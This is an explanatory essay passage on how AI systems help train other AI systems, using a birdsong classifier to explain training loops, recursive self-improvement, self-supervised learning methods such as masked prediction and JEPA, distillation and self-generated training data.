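# How AI systems improve other AI systems, and whether this can lead to general intelligence

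## What it means for one AI system to improve another

In machine learning, a training procedure fits a program to examples, so nobody has to write out the program's rules. Someone still has to collect the examples, choose the settings, write the training code and check the result. AI systems now do some of this work. They label and write training examples, search for good settings, and write and run training code. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as machines improving themselves, and about whether it could lead to general intelligence.

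Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the same facts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government and universities. It says that to some observers, the use of AI in AI research looks like the early stage of a feedback loop, while others find it about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets. One way to avoid arguing over labels is to ask, for each method, which part of the improvement the machine does and which part people fixed in advance.

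### A classifier for birdsong

Suppose a nature reserve wants software that identifies birds from recordings. Volunteers have labelled 5,000 ten-second clips, each with one of ten species. The classifier is a neural network, in effect a very long formula that takes in the sound of a clip and outputs ten probabilities, one for each species. The formula contains perhaps 200,000 adjustable numbers, called *parameters*.

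At the start the parameters are random, and so are the answers. Training changes them so as to lower a *loss*, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right species. If the clip holds a wren and the classifier gives the wren a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it gives the wren 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The average loss over all the clips is the *objective*, the quantity that training has to lower. (Some objectives, such as the score in a game, are there to be raised.) After each small batch of clips the training program computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and then takes a small step downhill:

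new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If it is too large, the loss jumps around, and if it is too small, training is very slow. The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that someone chooses before training begins and that training does not adjust. The number of layers in the network and the number of passes through the clips are also hyperparameters.

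A classifier can score well on clips simply by memorising them, so the volunteers split their clips into three sets. They train the classifier on 4,000 clips (the *training data*), compare versions of it on another 500 (the *validation data*), and keep the last 500 (the *test data*) for a single check at the end. The test clips must be separate from the validation clips because anyone who tries a hundred versions and keeps the one that does best on certain clips has slightly fitted the classifier to those clips too.

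A volunteer tries to improve the model by testing learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, each with two, four and eight layers, for a total of nine training runs. Her work consists of two nested loops. The *inner loop* trains a model, and the *outer loop* changes how that training is done and judges the result. The nine combinations are the *search space*, the set of alternatives she can try, and accuracy on the validation clips is the *evaluator*, the measure used to score each candidate.

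A program could run the outer loop just as well and test thousands of combinations overnight, but only within the space it was given. Suppose the volunteers identified the birds by sight, and half the clips labelled "marsh tit" are really of willow tits, which look almost the same. No learning rate will correct those labels, and the evaluator will give a higher score to a model that repeats the mistake, because the validation clips have the same wrong labels.

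An evaluator can be a test set, a program that checks an answer, a person, or another model. Toner and colleagues describe language models being used as judges "at massive scale" to filter training data and grade solutions. An evaluator's errors carry over into whatever it selects. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an automatic check for whether a grasp succeeded. The check misses whatever the sensors miss, so training can reinforce the error, and the robot then acts on it.

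### The layers of a learning system

Hyperparameters are only one of the places where someone, or something, could make the bird classifier better.

| Layer | A change to the bird classifier at this layer | Who or what usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | New values for the 200,000 numbers | The training program |
| Training data | More clips, corrected labels, artificial birdsong | People; models increasingly write, label and filter examples |
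| Hyperparameters | A learning rate of 0.003 and six layers | People, or a search program within ranges that people set |
| Learning rule | A different formula for turning gradients into steps | People, mostly by picking a published rule; in some research an outer loop learns the rule |
| Training code | A repaired bug, faster loading of audio, a new network design | Programmers, more and more with AI systems that write and run code |
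| Objective | A tenfold penalty for missing a rare species | People; in some systems a language model drafts the objective |
| Choice of problem | Listening for chainsaws instead of birds | People |

Machines do some of the work in nearly every row. In *self-supervised learning*, a model takes its target from the data itself instead of from human labels, for example by predicting a hidden second of a recording. *Meta-learning* trains a system across many tasks, such as recognizing the birds of sixty different regions, so that it learns the next task faster or better. Language models are first trained on large amounts of text and then go through *post-training*, which is any further training that shapes what they do. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for instance by running code and reading the results, so it can work on the training code directly.

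AI companies divide work in a similar way. Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers, whose tasks include writing code for experiments, fixing bugs and generating datasets, from research scientists, whose tasks include forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. In mid-2025 AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. One company employee at the workshop was using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model's attempts are scored and it learns from the scores. He could not have built nearly so many alone, but he himself had decided that future models should practise on such tasks.

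### Three claims that need different evidence

"AI is improving AI" can mean that an AI system improves another system, that a system improves itself, or that a system becomes better at making improvements. Writers switch between these meanings, and often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

Improving another system is the easiest kind of improvement to establish. For example, a search program improves the bird classifier by finding a better learning rate if the classifier then scores higher on clips used in neither its training nor the search, the gain lasts into later use, and the search program caused it. The volunteers can check the last condition by trying the same number of settings at random. The search program itself does not change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) does not count *ADAS*, a method in which one agent designs others, as self-improving for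 this reason, since the designer never works on itself.

A system improves itself when it makes a beneficial change to itself and that change lasts. The coding agent from the 2025 paper, for example, edits its own codebase. The bird classifier would be a more modest example if it labelled new recordings and trained on the labels it was most confident about. To tell whether a system has improved itself, one has to know what changed and whether the change lasted, as well as whether its score rose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes adaptation that disappears at the next reset from a gain that shows up in later, independent attempts.

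Whether a system improves itself also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the training program counts as part of the bird classifier, then all ordinary training is self-improvement and the term means very little. The system can also be a whole laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for improvement through an arrangement of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, with no single program rewriting itself. Either boundary is defensible, but anyone who claims self-improvement has to say which one they mean.

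The idea of a system that becomes better at improving goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the early computer scientist I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process later became known as *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improved system is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, based the definition on a growing capacity to improve rather than on better performance at a task.

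Han and colleagues put the distinction into two equations. Let *x* be the learner, the part that does the task, and φ the improver: the procedures that select experience, construct feedback, produce updates and decide which of them to keep. *D* is the experience available in round *t*. Then

x(t+1) = U[φ(t)] (x(t), D(t))

φ(t+1) = R (φ(t), x(t), D(t))

The first line describes learning, in which the current improver φ turns the current learner *x* and some experience *D* into a better learner. The second line describes an operation *R* that revises the improver. The process becomes recursive when the revised φ is used in the first line for the next update. For the bird classifier, *x* is the set of parameters, φ is everything in the outer loop plus the training code, and *D* is the recordings. Only the first line applies to the classifier that trains on its own labels, so it may improve for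 years, but always in the same way. Luo and colleagues make the general point that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions without being recursive.

A change to φ is not necessarily an improvement, since a rewritten search program may be worse than the old one. Han and colleagues propose giving the old and new improvers the same starting learner and the same resources, then comparing the results on independent tests. Suppose the old search program takes a fresh classifier from 70 to 78 per cent accuracy in twenty training runs, and the rewritten one takes an identical classifier from 70 to 82. With enough repeats to rule out luck, that is evidence that the rewritten program is a better improver. If the rewritten program had instead started from the 78 per cent classifier and reached 82, we could conclude almost nothing about the rewrite, because the old program might also have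 reached 82 with another twenty runs. Most curves of rising performance come from this second kind of comparison.

Even a clear improvement might not be repeated. The criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is that a successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information, and that such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. A benchmark score is not a substitute for this test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a paper on coding agents that modify themselves, cites earlier work in which an agent's current score did not always match its potential for further self-improvement.

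*Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that could edit their own code and wrote themselves tools for measuring their performance and for storing what earlier generations had learned. The paper takes this as a sign that the system "is improving its own ability to improve". Reading the code can show that φ changed, but the matched comparison is needed to show how much the change helped. In robotics, Luo and colleagues find support for better behaviour, better later learning and better learning procedures, but no physical study so far that isolates a gain due to recursion.

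*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "recursive" more loosely, counting automated hyperparameter tuning among the weak recursive loops "arguably already at play". That is fair if the loop includes the people who use the tuned model in their next round of research. But a tuned bird classifier on its own contributes nothing to the next round of tuning.

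How much humans help is a separate question from whether the improvements compound. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system generates its own tasks, obtains its own feedback, and proposes, selects and commits its own updates. A search program can run unattended without ever getting better at searching, and a laboratory that relies on human researchers can still get better at improving its models every month. The rising share of AI-written code or AI-led research that AI companies now report therefore does not by itself show that the improvements compound.

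### Narrow systems, general intelligence and self-reflection

The bird classifier is a *narrow system*, meaning it does well only on the kind of task it was built for. A narrow system can still be strong. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as systems that are superhuman in a single domain.

*General intelligence* is the ability to handle new kinds of problem, including ones that nobody has set up in advance. Most writers would accept something like that sentence, and they part company when they try to make it measurable. One source of trouble is the choice of tasks. Genewein and colleagues speak of "most cognitive tasks", which leaves a list to argue over. Their formal anchor avoids the list by including everything. It is a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the report's authors, proposed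 in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler environments have a smaller K and count for more. The score is continuous, and its definition does not refer to humans. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because K is not computable.

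Practical definitions therefore compare machines with people, and must specify which people. Genewein and colleagues define an artificial general intelligence as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median individual today. They include "today" because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, which raises the standard. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and using it. The report therefore compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with technology fixed at 2010 levels.

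Definitions of general intelligence also differ over whether to measure what a system can already do or how well it learns. François Chollet's definition, for example, is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A model that did most office work as well as a median employee but learned nothing after its training would come close to general intelligence by the first measure and fall well short by the second. Much of the argument over whether current methods can lead to general intelligence depends on this choice.

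*Self-reflection* here means a system's ability to assess its own knowledge and methods and to change how it learns as a result. The term does not imply consciousness. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can test whether a system estimates its own limitations and tells knowledge from assumption, but that passing these tests would not establish subjective experience.

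The bird classifier has a small part of the first half of this ability. When it gives the wren a score of only 0.4, the score is a rough measure of its uncertainty, but nothing in the system acts on it. A reflective version would find that it fails on clips recorded in rain, work out that its training data contained hardly any such clips, collect more, and check the weather in every new batch of recordings before training on it.

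## Self-supervised learning: training signals taken from the data

Labelling takes time, and one recorder collects more sound in a day than the reserve's volunteers labelled for their classifier. Self-supervised learning uses the unlabelled sound by training a model to predict hidden parts of it. People still write the rules for what to hide and how to score the predictions.

### Turning data into exercises

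Language models predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If every word is a token, the sentence "The wren sang from the hedge" contains five exercises: predict "wren" from "The", then "sang" from "The wren", and so on up to "hedge". Each time, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average penalty over all N predictions:

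loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token | earlier tokens)

This is the bird classifier's loss with the next token in place of the species. The loss is 1.39 nats when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25 (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and 0.69 nats when it gives 0.5. Doubling the probability always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. The average never reaches zero, because text can often continue in more than one way (a wren can also sing from a wall, for example). But a sentence that begins "The capital of Mongolia is" has one sensible continuation, and a model with "Ulaanbaatar" stored in its parameters has a lower loss on it. Learning anything else that makes text more predictable also lowers the loss, including spelling, grammar, arithmetic and the plots of novels, although nobody listed these subjects in advance.

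*Masked prediction* removes pieces from anywhere in the example. For birdsong, a program turns the clip into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. It cuts the picture into, say, 256 small squares and hides 192 of them. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the other 64 into lists of numbers (a *representation*), and another part, the decoder, uses these to predict the hidden squares. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted squares and the real ones. If the program hides too little, the model can do well by copying from neighbouring squares. This is especially a problem with video, because whatever is missing from one frame is usually still there in the next. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier video model, VideoMAE, addressed this by hiding the same region in every frame, which made it possible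 to hide 90 to 95 per cent of a clip.

*Contrastive learning* rebuilds nothing. A program makes two altered versions of each clip, perhaps one with added rain and one with the volume turned down, and trains the encoder to give the two similar representations and to keep other clips at a distance. For a clip *i* with partner *i′*, the usual loss is

loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s(i, i′)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

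Here *s* is the similarity of two representations, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and the sum runs over the partner and every other clip *k* in the batch. The temperature τ is a hyperparameter that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from the batch, so the loss is again cross-entropy. If the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and two other clips have 0.3 and 0.1, then at τ = 0.5 the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48, while at τ = 0.1 the fraction is 0.99 and the encoder can learn almost nothing more from this example. The choice of alterations also determines what the encoder will ignore, so shifting the pitch would be a poor choice for birds, whose calls differ in pitch.

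Rebuilding has a weakness of its own, which is that much of what a program hides cannot be predicted at all. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. The *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, therefore predicts the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. In V-JEPA 2, a program hides blocks of a video and an encoder E processes the patches that remain. A smaller network, the predictor P, takes the result together with the positions of the hidden patches and predicts the representation at those positions. A target encoder E′ processes the complete video and supplies the answer. The loss is the average absolute difference over the hidden patches:

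loss = | P(E(visible patches), hidden positions) − E′(complete video) |

If both encoders output the same numbers for every video, the loss is zero but the representation is worthless. Researchers call this *collapse*. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by making E′ a slow-moving average of E and blocking gradients through E′. This works in practice, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that it has no mathematical guarantee. They drop the second encoder and the predictor, and add a penalty that pushes the representations in each batch towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so the penalty rules it out. *VJEPA* (2026) instead replaces V-JEPA's single prediction with a probability distribution over possible futures.

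The targets in V-JEPA 2 shift as the encoder changes, so a falling loss is poor evidence that the representation is improving. For this reason, *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues V-JEPA's training on surgical video, relies on outside tests.

### A bird classifier from few labels

Suppose the reserve has 200,000 unlabelled clips and only twenty labelled clips for each of its ten species. A volunteer pretrains an encoder on the unlabelled clips by masked prediction, then discards the decoder and freezes the encoder's parameters. The encoder now turns any clip into, say, 384 numbers. She trains a *linear probe* on these numbers, a single layer with 384 weights and one offset per species, or 3,850 parameters in all. Two hundred labelled clips are far too few to train a network from scratch, but they can be enough for the probe if the encoder gives similar songs similar numbers. With more labels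 and computing time, she could *fine-tune*, which means adjusting the encoder's parameters as well.

The names still come from the labels, so pretraining does not correct the mislabelled willow tits, even if the encoder puts them in a group of their own.

In *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained a system of this kind, Bird-MAE, on 1.7 million bird sounds. On BirdSet, a collection of bird-sound tests, it beat the best earlier models by an average of 15 percentage points in mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the species present in a recording above those that are absent. With the encoder frozen, a probe that compares each patch of the spectrogram with learned prototypes of each species scored up to 37 points higher than a linear probe and came within about 3.3 points of full fine-tuning on average.

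Self-supervision accounts for only part of this. Rauch and colleagues also changed the decoder, the share of patches to hide, the batch size and the fine-tuning, and they argue that pretraining on bird sounds is not enough without such changes. The pretraining was also not entirely free of labels. The team cut the original 3.4 million sounds by half, partly by capping the number per species, which requires knowing the species.

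Birdsong also has a great many labels, because hobbyists upload and name recordings. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name on labelled recordings, and it achieved the best reported results on BirdSet a few months after Bird-MAE. It also transfers well to animals that were rare in its training data. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes on a few labelled sounds of marine mammals, and the Perch 2.0 encoder beat the alternatives, including the self-supervised bird model BirdAVES, on most tasks. So self-supervision may add little where labels are as plentiful as they were for Perch 2.0, whose training data covered 14,597 labelled species. The case for it is strongest where labels are rare or expensive, as with medical scans, or where there is far more data than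 anyone could label.

### Images, video and a robot arm

DINOv3, an image model from Meta, is a test of the method at very large scale. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters without labels. The program cuts two large and eight small crops from each image, and a "student" network has to match, from one crop, the output that a "teacher" produces from another crop of the same image. The teacher is a running average of the student. The full objective combines three losses:

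L = L(DINO) + L(iBOT) + 0.1 × L(Koleo)

L(DINO) compares whole crops, L(iBOT) compares hidden patches, and L(Koleo) spreads out the representations in a batch. With the encoder frozen, the model scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, and 63.0 on ADE20k, a test of labelling what each pixel shows. Siméoni and colleagues report that it outperformed specialised systems on these tasks.

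One episode in the training shows how the work was divided. As the run went on, the model kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at marking regions within them. The training loss gave no warning. The team found the fault with labelled tests and with maps of how similar each patch was to the others, and then designed a repair, *Gram anchoring*. It takes an earlier version of the same model, from before the decline, and penalises the current model when the pattern of similarities between patches drifts away from the old one:

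L(Gram) = ‖ X Xᵀ − X₀ X₀ᵀ ‖²

Each row of X is the current representation of one patch, X₀ holds the earlier model's version, and X Xᵀ lists the similarity of every pair of patches. The representations can still change as long as the similarities between them stay the same. Scores on region tasks improved markedly within 10,000 steps. The system supplied the standard for its own correction, but people noticed that it needed correcting and chose which earlier version to trust. That choice matters. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which a different reference model mainly helped a smaller network match the same point across two views, but in a larger network mainly made visual properties such as colour easier to recover.

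V-JEPA 2 used the JEPA method to learn from more than a million hours of video. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) had described an earlier V-JEPA that did well with few labelled examples. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether a model can distinguish actions that look alike in a still frame, a probe on the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder reached 77.3 per cent, compared with 69.7 for the best rival video encoder and 50.7 for DINOv2, which learned from still images. The encoders learned from different data, as Assran and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures don't show how much the training objective contributed. On a test of predicting a cook's action one second ahead, the right action was among V-JEPA 2's top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, up from 27.6 for the previous best system.

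The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an extra input. To act, the program uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the representation of a goal photograph, makes the first movement and plans again. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the program picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation, managed 15 and 10 per cent. Just grasping the box proved harder, and the program succeeded in 25 per cent of trials and Octo in none. These numbers are rough because there were only ten trials per task. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, and for the pick-and-place tasks they supplied photographs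 of the intermediate steps.

LeVJEPA, the simpler successor from August 2026, matched or beat V-JEPA 2 when both were trained on the same data, using 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing. Much of the saving comes from randomly discarding 95 per cent of the patches, which also raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 33.9 to 47.6 per cent. But the comparison used a small sample of video and models of modest size. The full V-JEPA 2 scores about 85 per cent on ImageNet, and it is not yet known whether the simpler method keeps its advantage at that scale.

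### What people still choose

| Choice | Bird-MAE | DINOv3 | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.7 million bird sounds, with a cap per species and recording | 1.7 billion images out of 17 billion from Instagram, plus images similar to chosen datasets, plus public datasets | 22 million videos and images from five sources, with hand-tuned weights |
| What to hide | 75% of the spectrogram patches | Everything outside a crop; some patches within it | Blocks that run through the video |
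| Objective | Rebuild the hidden patches | Three weighted losses, and later Gram anchoring | Predict the target encoder's output |
| When to stop | After 150 passes through the data | After a million steps, then a repair phase | After 252,000 steps |

Machines have made the most progress in choosing data. To sort the 17 billion Instagram images, Siméoni and colleagues grouped similar ones using the representations of the previous model, DINOv2, then sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. In shorter test runs, this raised accuracy on iNaturalist, a test of identifying plants and animals, from 70.1 to 81.3 per cent, although one of the two ImageNet scores fell from 80.1 to 79.4. Mixing in images that resembled hand-picked datasets raised the iNaturalist score to 87.0 and that ImageNet score to 84.6. An older model thus measurably improved the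 training of a newer one, but people designed the sorting, set the number of groups and decided which tests counted.

Those tests can directly shape the training data. Assran and colleagues selected scenes from 1.4 million hours of YouTube video that resembled the training sets of four video benchmarks. Training on these scenes instead of unselected video raised the average score on six tests by 1.4 points. They kept the benchmarks' validation videos out of the pool, so the method is legitimate. But three of the six tests were among the four benchmarks used to select the data, so the gain is weaker evidence of improvement on video in general.

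Labels also come back at the end of the process, because the evaluator needs them even though the exercises don't. Siméoni and colleagues kept the learning rate constant so that they could keep training as long as results on other tasks improved, and those tasks mostly have human labels. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, add that designing the rule for making the exercises usually takes considerable expertise as well. In terms of the two equations for learner and improver, self-supervised training changes the learner *x* a great deal but leaves the improver φ as people built it.

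### Good prediction without Newton's law

The hope behind self-supervised learning is that a model has to understand the world to predict it well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a case where the right answer is known, by checking whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law explains that shape, and it can also be used to answer questions that Kepler's rules can't, such as how strong the force is.

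The team simulated ten million solar systems, wrote the positions of the planets as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens to learn from. Its predictions for new solar systems were close to perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet. If it already worked with masses, distances and velocities internally, a few examples should have been enough. The forces came out badly wrong. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best described the model's answers, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

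F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not contain the distance between planet and sun at all. When the researchers gave the same task to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Several kinds of network, trained on the moves of 20 million games, nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. It had kept as much information about the board as it needed for the next move. The researchers also tested how often a model treats two sequences of moves alike when both lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it, though the four other kinds of network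 they tried did improve.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the way the experiment represented positions. It sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, which the model initially treated as unrelated symbols. The model had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it only partly did. The researchers gave their own model plain numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. What this model learned depended on how many past positions it received. When it received the last 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), as if it were following Kepler. When it received only the last two, they could read the gravitational force instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

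So a transformer can come to represent Newtonian forces, but this one did so because people who knew the answer had cut its input down to the two positions that Newton's law needs. When given the longer history, the model fitted ellipses and predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would have selected the Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues show that the force is present inside the model, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses such quantities when it takes on a new task, and they warn that a quantity can be readable in a model that doesn't use it.

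Both experiments used small models trained only on orbits. A large language model can also learn Newton's law from its training text, which states the law in words and symbols, though it may not apply the law to unfamiliar data.

### LeCun's case against text prediction

LeCun is a co-author of both V-JEPA 2 and LeVJEPA, and he has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. Most of what a child knows about objects, weight and movement comes from watching and touching, and people rarely bother to write it down, so on his view a model that learns from text is missing the foundation. Dupoux and colleagues also mention the limited supply of good text. Another of LeCun's arguments is about errors. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and no later token can bring it back, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is

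(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and below 1 per cent after 500.

Even so, broad abilities have kept emerging from text prediction. Models trained to predict text learned to translate, program and answer chemistry exam questions, though nobody set these as separate targets. They also became able to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Text also contains more information about the physical world than one might expect. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that a map of the world can be read from a language model's internal representations of place names. The formula above also assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a model can recover from mistakes by checking its working, or by running its code and reading the error message. As a small example, adding noise during training kept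 the orbit models close to the true path, whereas without it their errors grew until planets fell into the sun. Errors can also accumulate when a model predicts in a learned representation, and Assran and colleagues list this among the limits of their robot planner.

Today's language models owe part of their ability to post-training, and many also learn from images, so their success shows that text prediction is a very good start but leaves open how far it would go alone. Their success weakens LeCun's argument about errors more than his argument about physical experience, since a model can describe how to grasp a box and still be useless for controlling a robot arm. LeCun's alternative has not yet shown comparable breadth. V-JEPA 2 answers questions about video well, but only after researchers connect it to a language model.

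## Models that produce training data for other models

A model that predicts hidden parts of sound recordings can learn a lot about birdsong without learning any bird's name. Names, answers and worked solutions must be supplied separately, and other models now write many of them.

### Teachers and students

Suppose the reserve has a large classifier on an office computer and wants a small one for battery-powered recorders in the woods. The volunteers run the large model, the *teacher*, on all their unlabelled clips and train the small one, the *student*, on its outputs. This method is *distillation*. A volunteer's label for a clip might be "willow tit" and nothing more. The teacher might output 0.55 for willow tit, 0.44 for marsh tit and 0.01 for everything else, so the student also learns that the two birds sound alike. Its loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

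loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

The sum runs over the ten species. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student copies the teacher's mistakes too. A teacher that is a language model often just writes text, and the student learns to predict that text token by token.

A teacher can also help to choose data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. The researchers chose to select pages for educational value and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, rate a sample. They then trained a classifier on those ratings to sort the rest. Training on the pages that passed improved results on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by 12 per cent over training on unfiltered text.

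In *pseudo-labelling*, a model trains on labels it produced itself, like the bird classifier that labels new recordings and keeps its most confident guesses. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) explains how this can help in linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. Part of the model's error comes from random noise in its few original labels, and refitting the model to its own predictions averages out some of that noise. But each refit also loses some of the real pattern. From round to round, the error from noise shrinks while the error from the lost pattern grows, so the total error can fall for a while and then rise.

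Training a model on its own labels can quickly make it worse. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model learned to mark the words a speaker stresses, starting from human labels for 1 per cent of the data. When it made 50 passes through the data before each relabelling, the F1 score of its labels, which penalises both missed and false marks, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most reliable results, but the researchers had to find that number by trying several.

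### Generating answers and filtering them

Filtering a model's outputs by its confidence is risky, because a model can be confidently wrong. STaR, a method from 2022, instead filters by whether the final answer is correct. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, from the Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), describes how a language model writes out its reasoning for each problem in a set, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and the model trains on those. The model writes all the reasoning, but people supply the problems and the answer key.

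How much such a loop gains depends on the filter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. An evaluator that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones keeps 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 79 per cent of the new training set is correct. An evaluator that accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones keeps 180 and 280, and only 39 per cent of the set is correct. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by

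share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted

which is 9 for the first evaluator and 1.5 for the second.

With the second evaluator, the model would take ten rounds to exceed 95 per cent if it matched its training set after every round and the evaluator stayed as accurate as before. In practice, an evaluator tends to miss the same errors every time. Training then reinforces those errors, as with the robot's grasp check, and the evaluator becomes less and less useful.

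This arithmetic helps explain why mathematics and code improved first. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, and it will accept very few wrong answers, though bad reasoning can produce the right number and tests can miss a bug. No existing program can check a short story or a business plan as reliably.

### The gap between generating and checking

Without an answer key, a model might check its own answers, provided that checking is easier than answering. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether it is. Their *generation-verification gap* is the improvement that comes from the check alone, before any training:

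gap = accuracy of the answers that pass − accuracy of all answers

The two evaluators in the example have gaps of 49 and 9 points. The loop also needs the model's answers to vary. If a model always solves the same 300 questions and never solves the others, even a perfect filter returns only questions the model could already answer.

Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each question 128 times and check every answer. On trivia questions, keeping only the answers that passed the model's own check raised accuracy by less than 1 point for every size of Qwen-2, a family of open models, even though the largest version answered 41 per cent correctly. This makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned a fact has no way to check it either. A finished Sudoku grid, however, is much easier to check than to fill in. On small four-by-four puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 was right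 in 8.8 per cent of all its attempts, but in 25.8 per cent of those that passed its own check. The three smaller versions gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that they lacked the reasoning to check a grid, even with explicit instructions.

When the team ran the whole loop on school maths problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. It did not last noticeably longer in larger models, across sizes from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first-round gain came from smaller models learning to write their answers in the required format rather than getting better at maths.

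### Models that set their own problems

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without human problems and answer keys altogether. They started with two copies of one language model. One copy, the *Challenger*, writes maths questions, and the other, the *Solver*, answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

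reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

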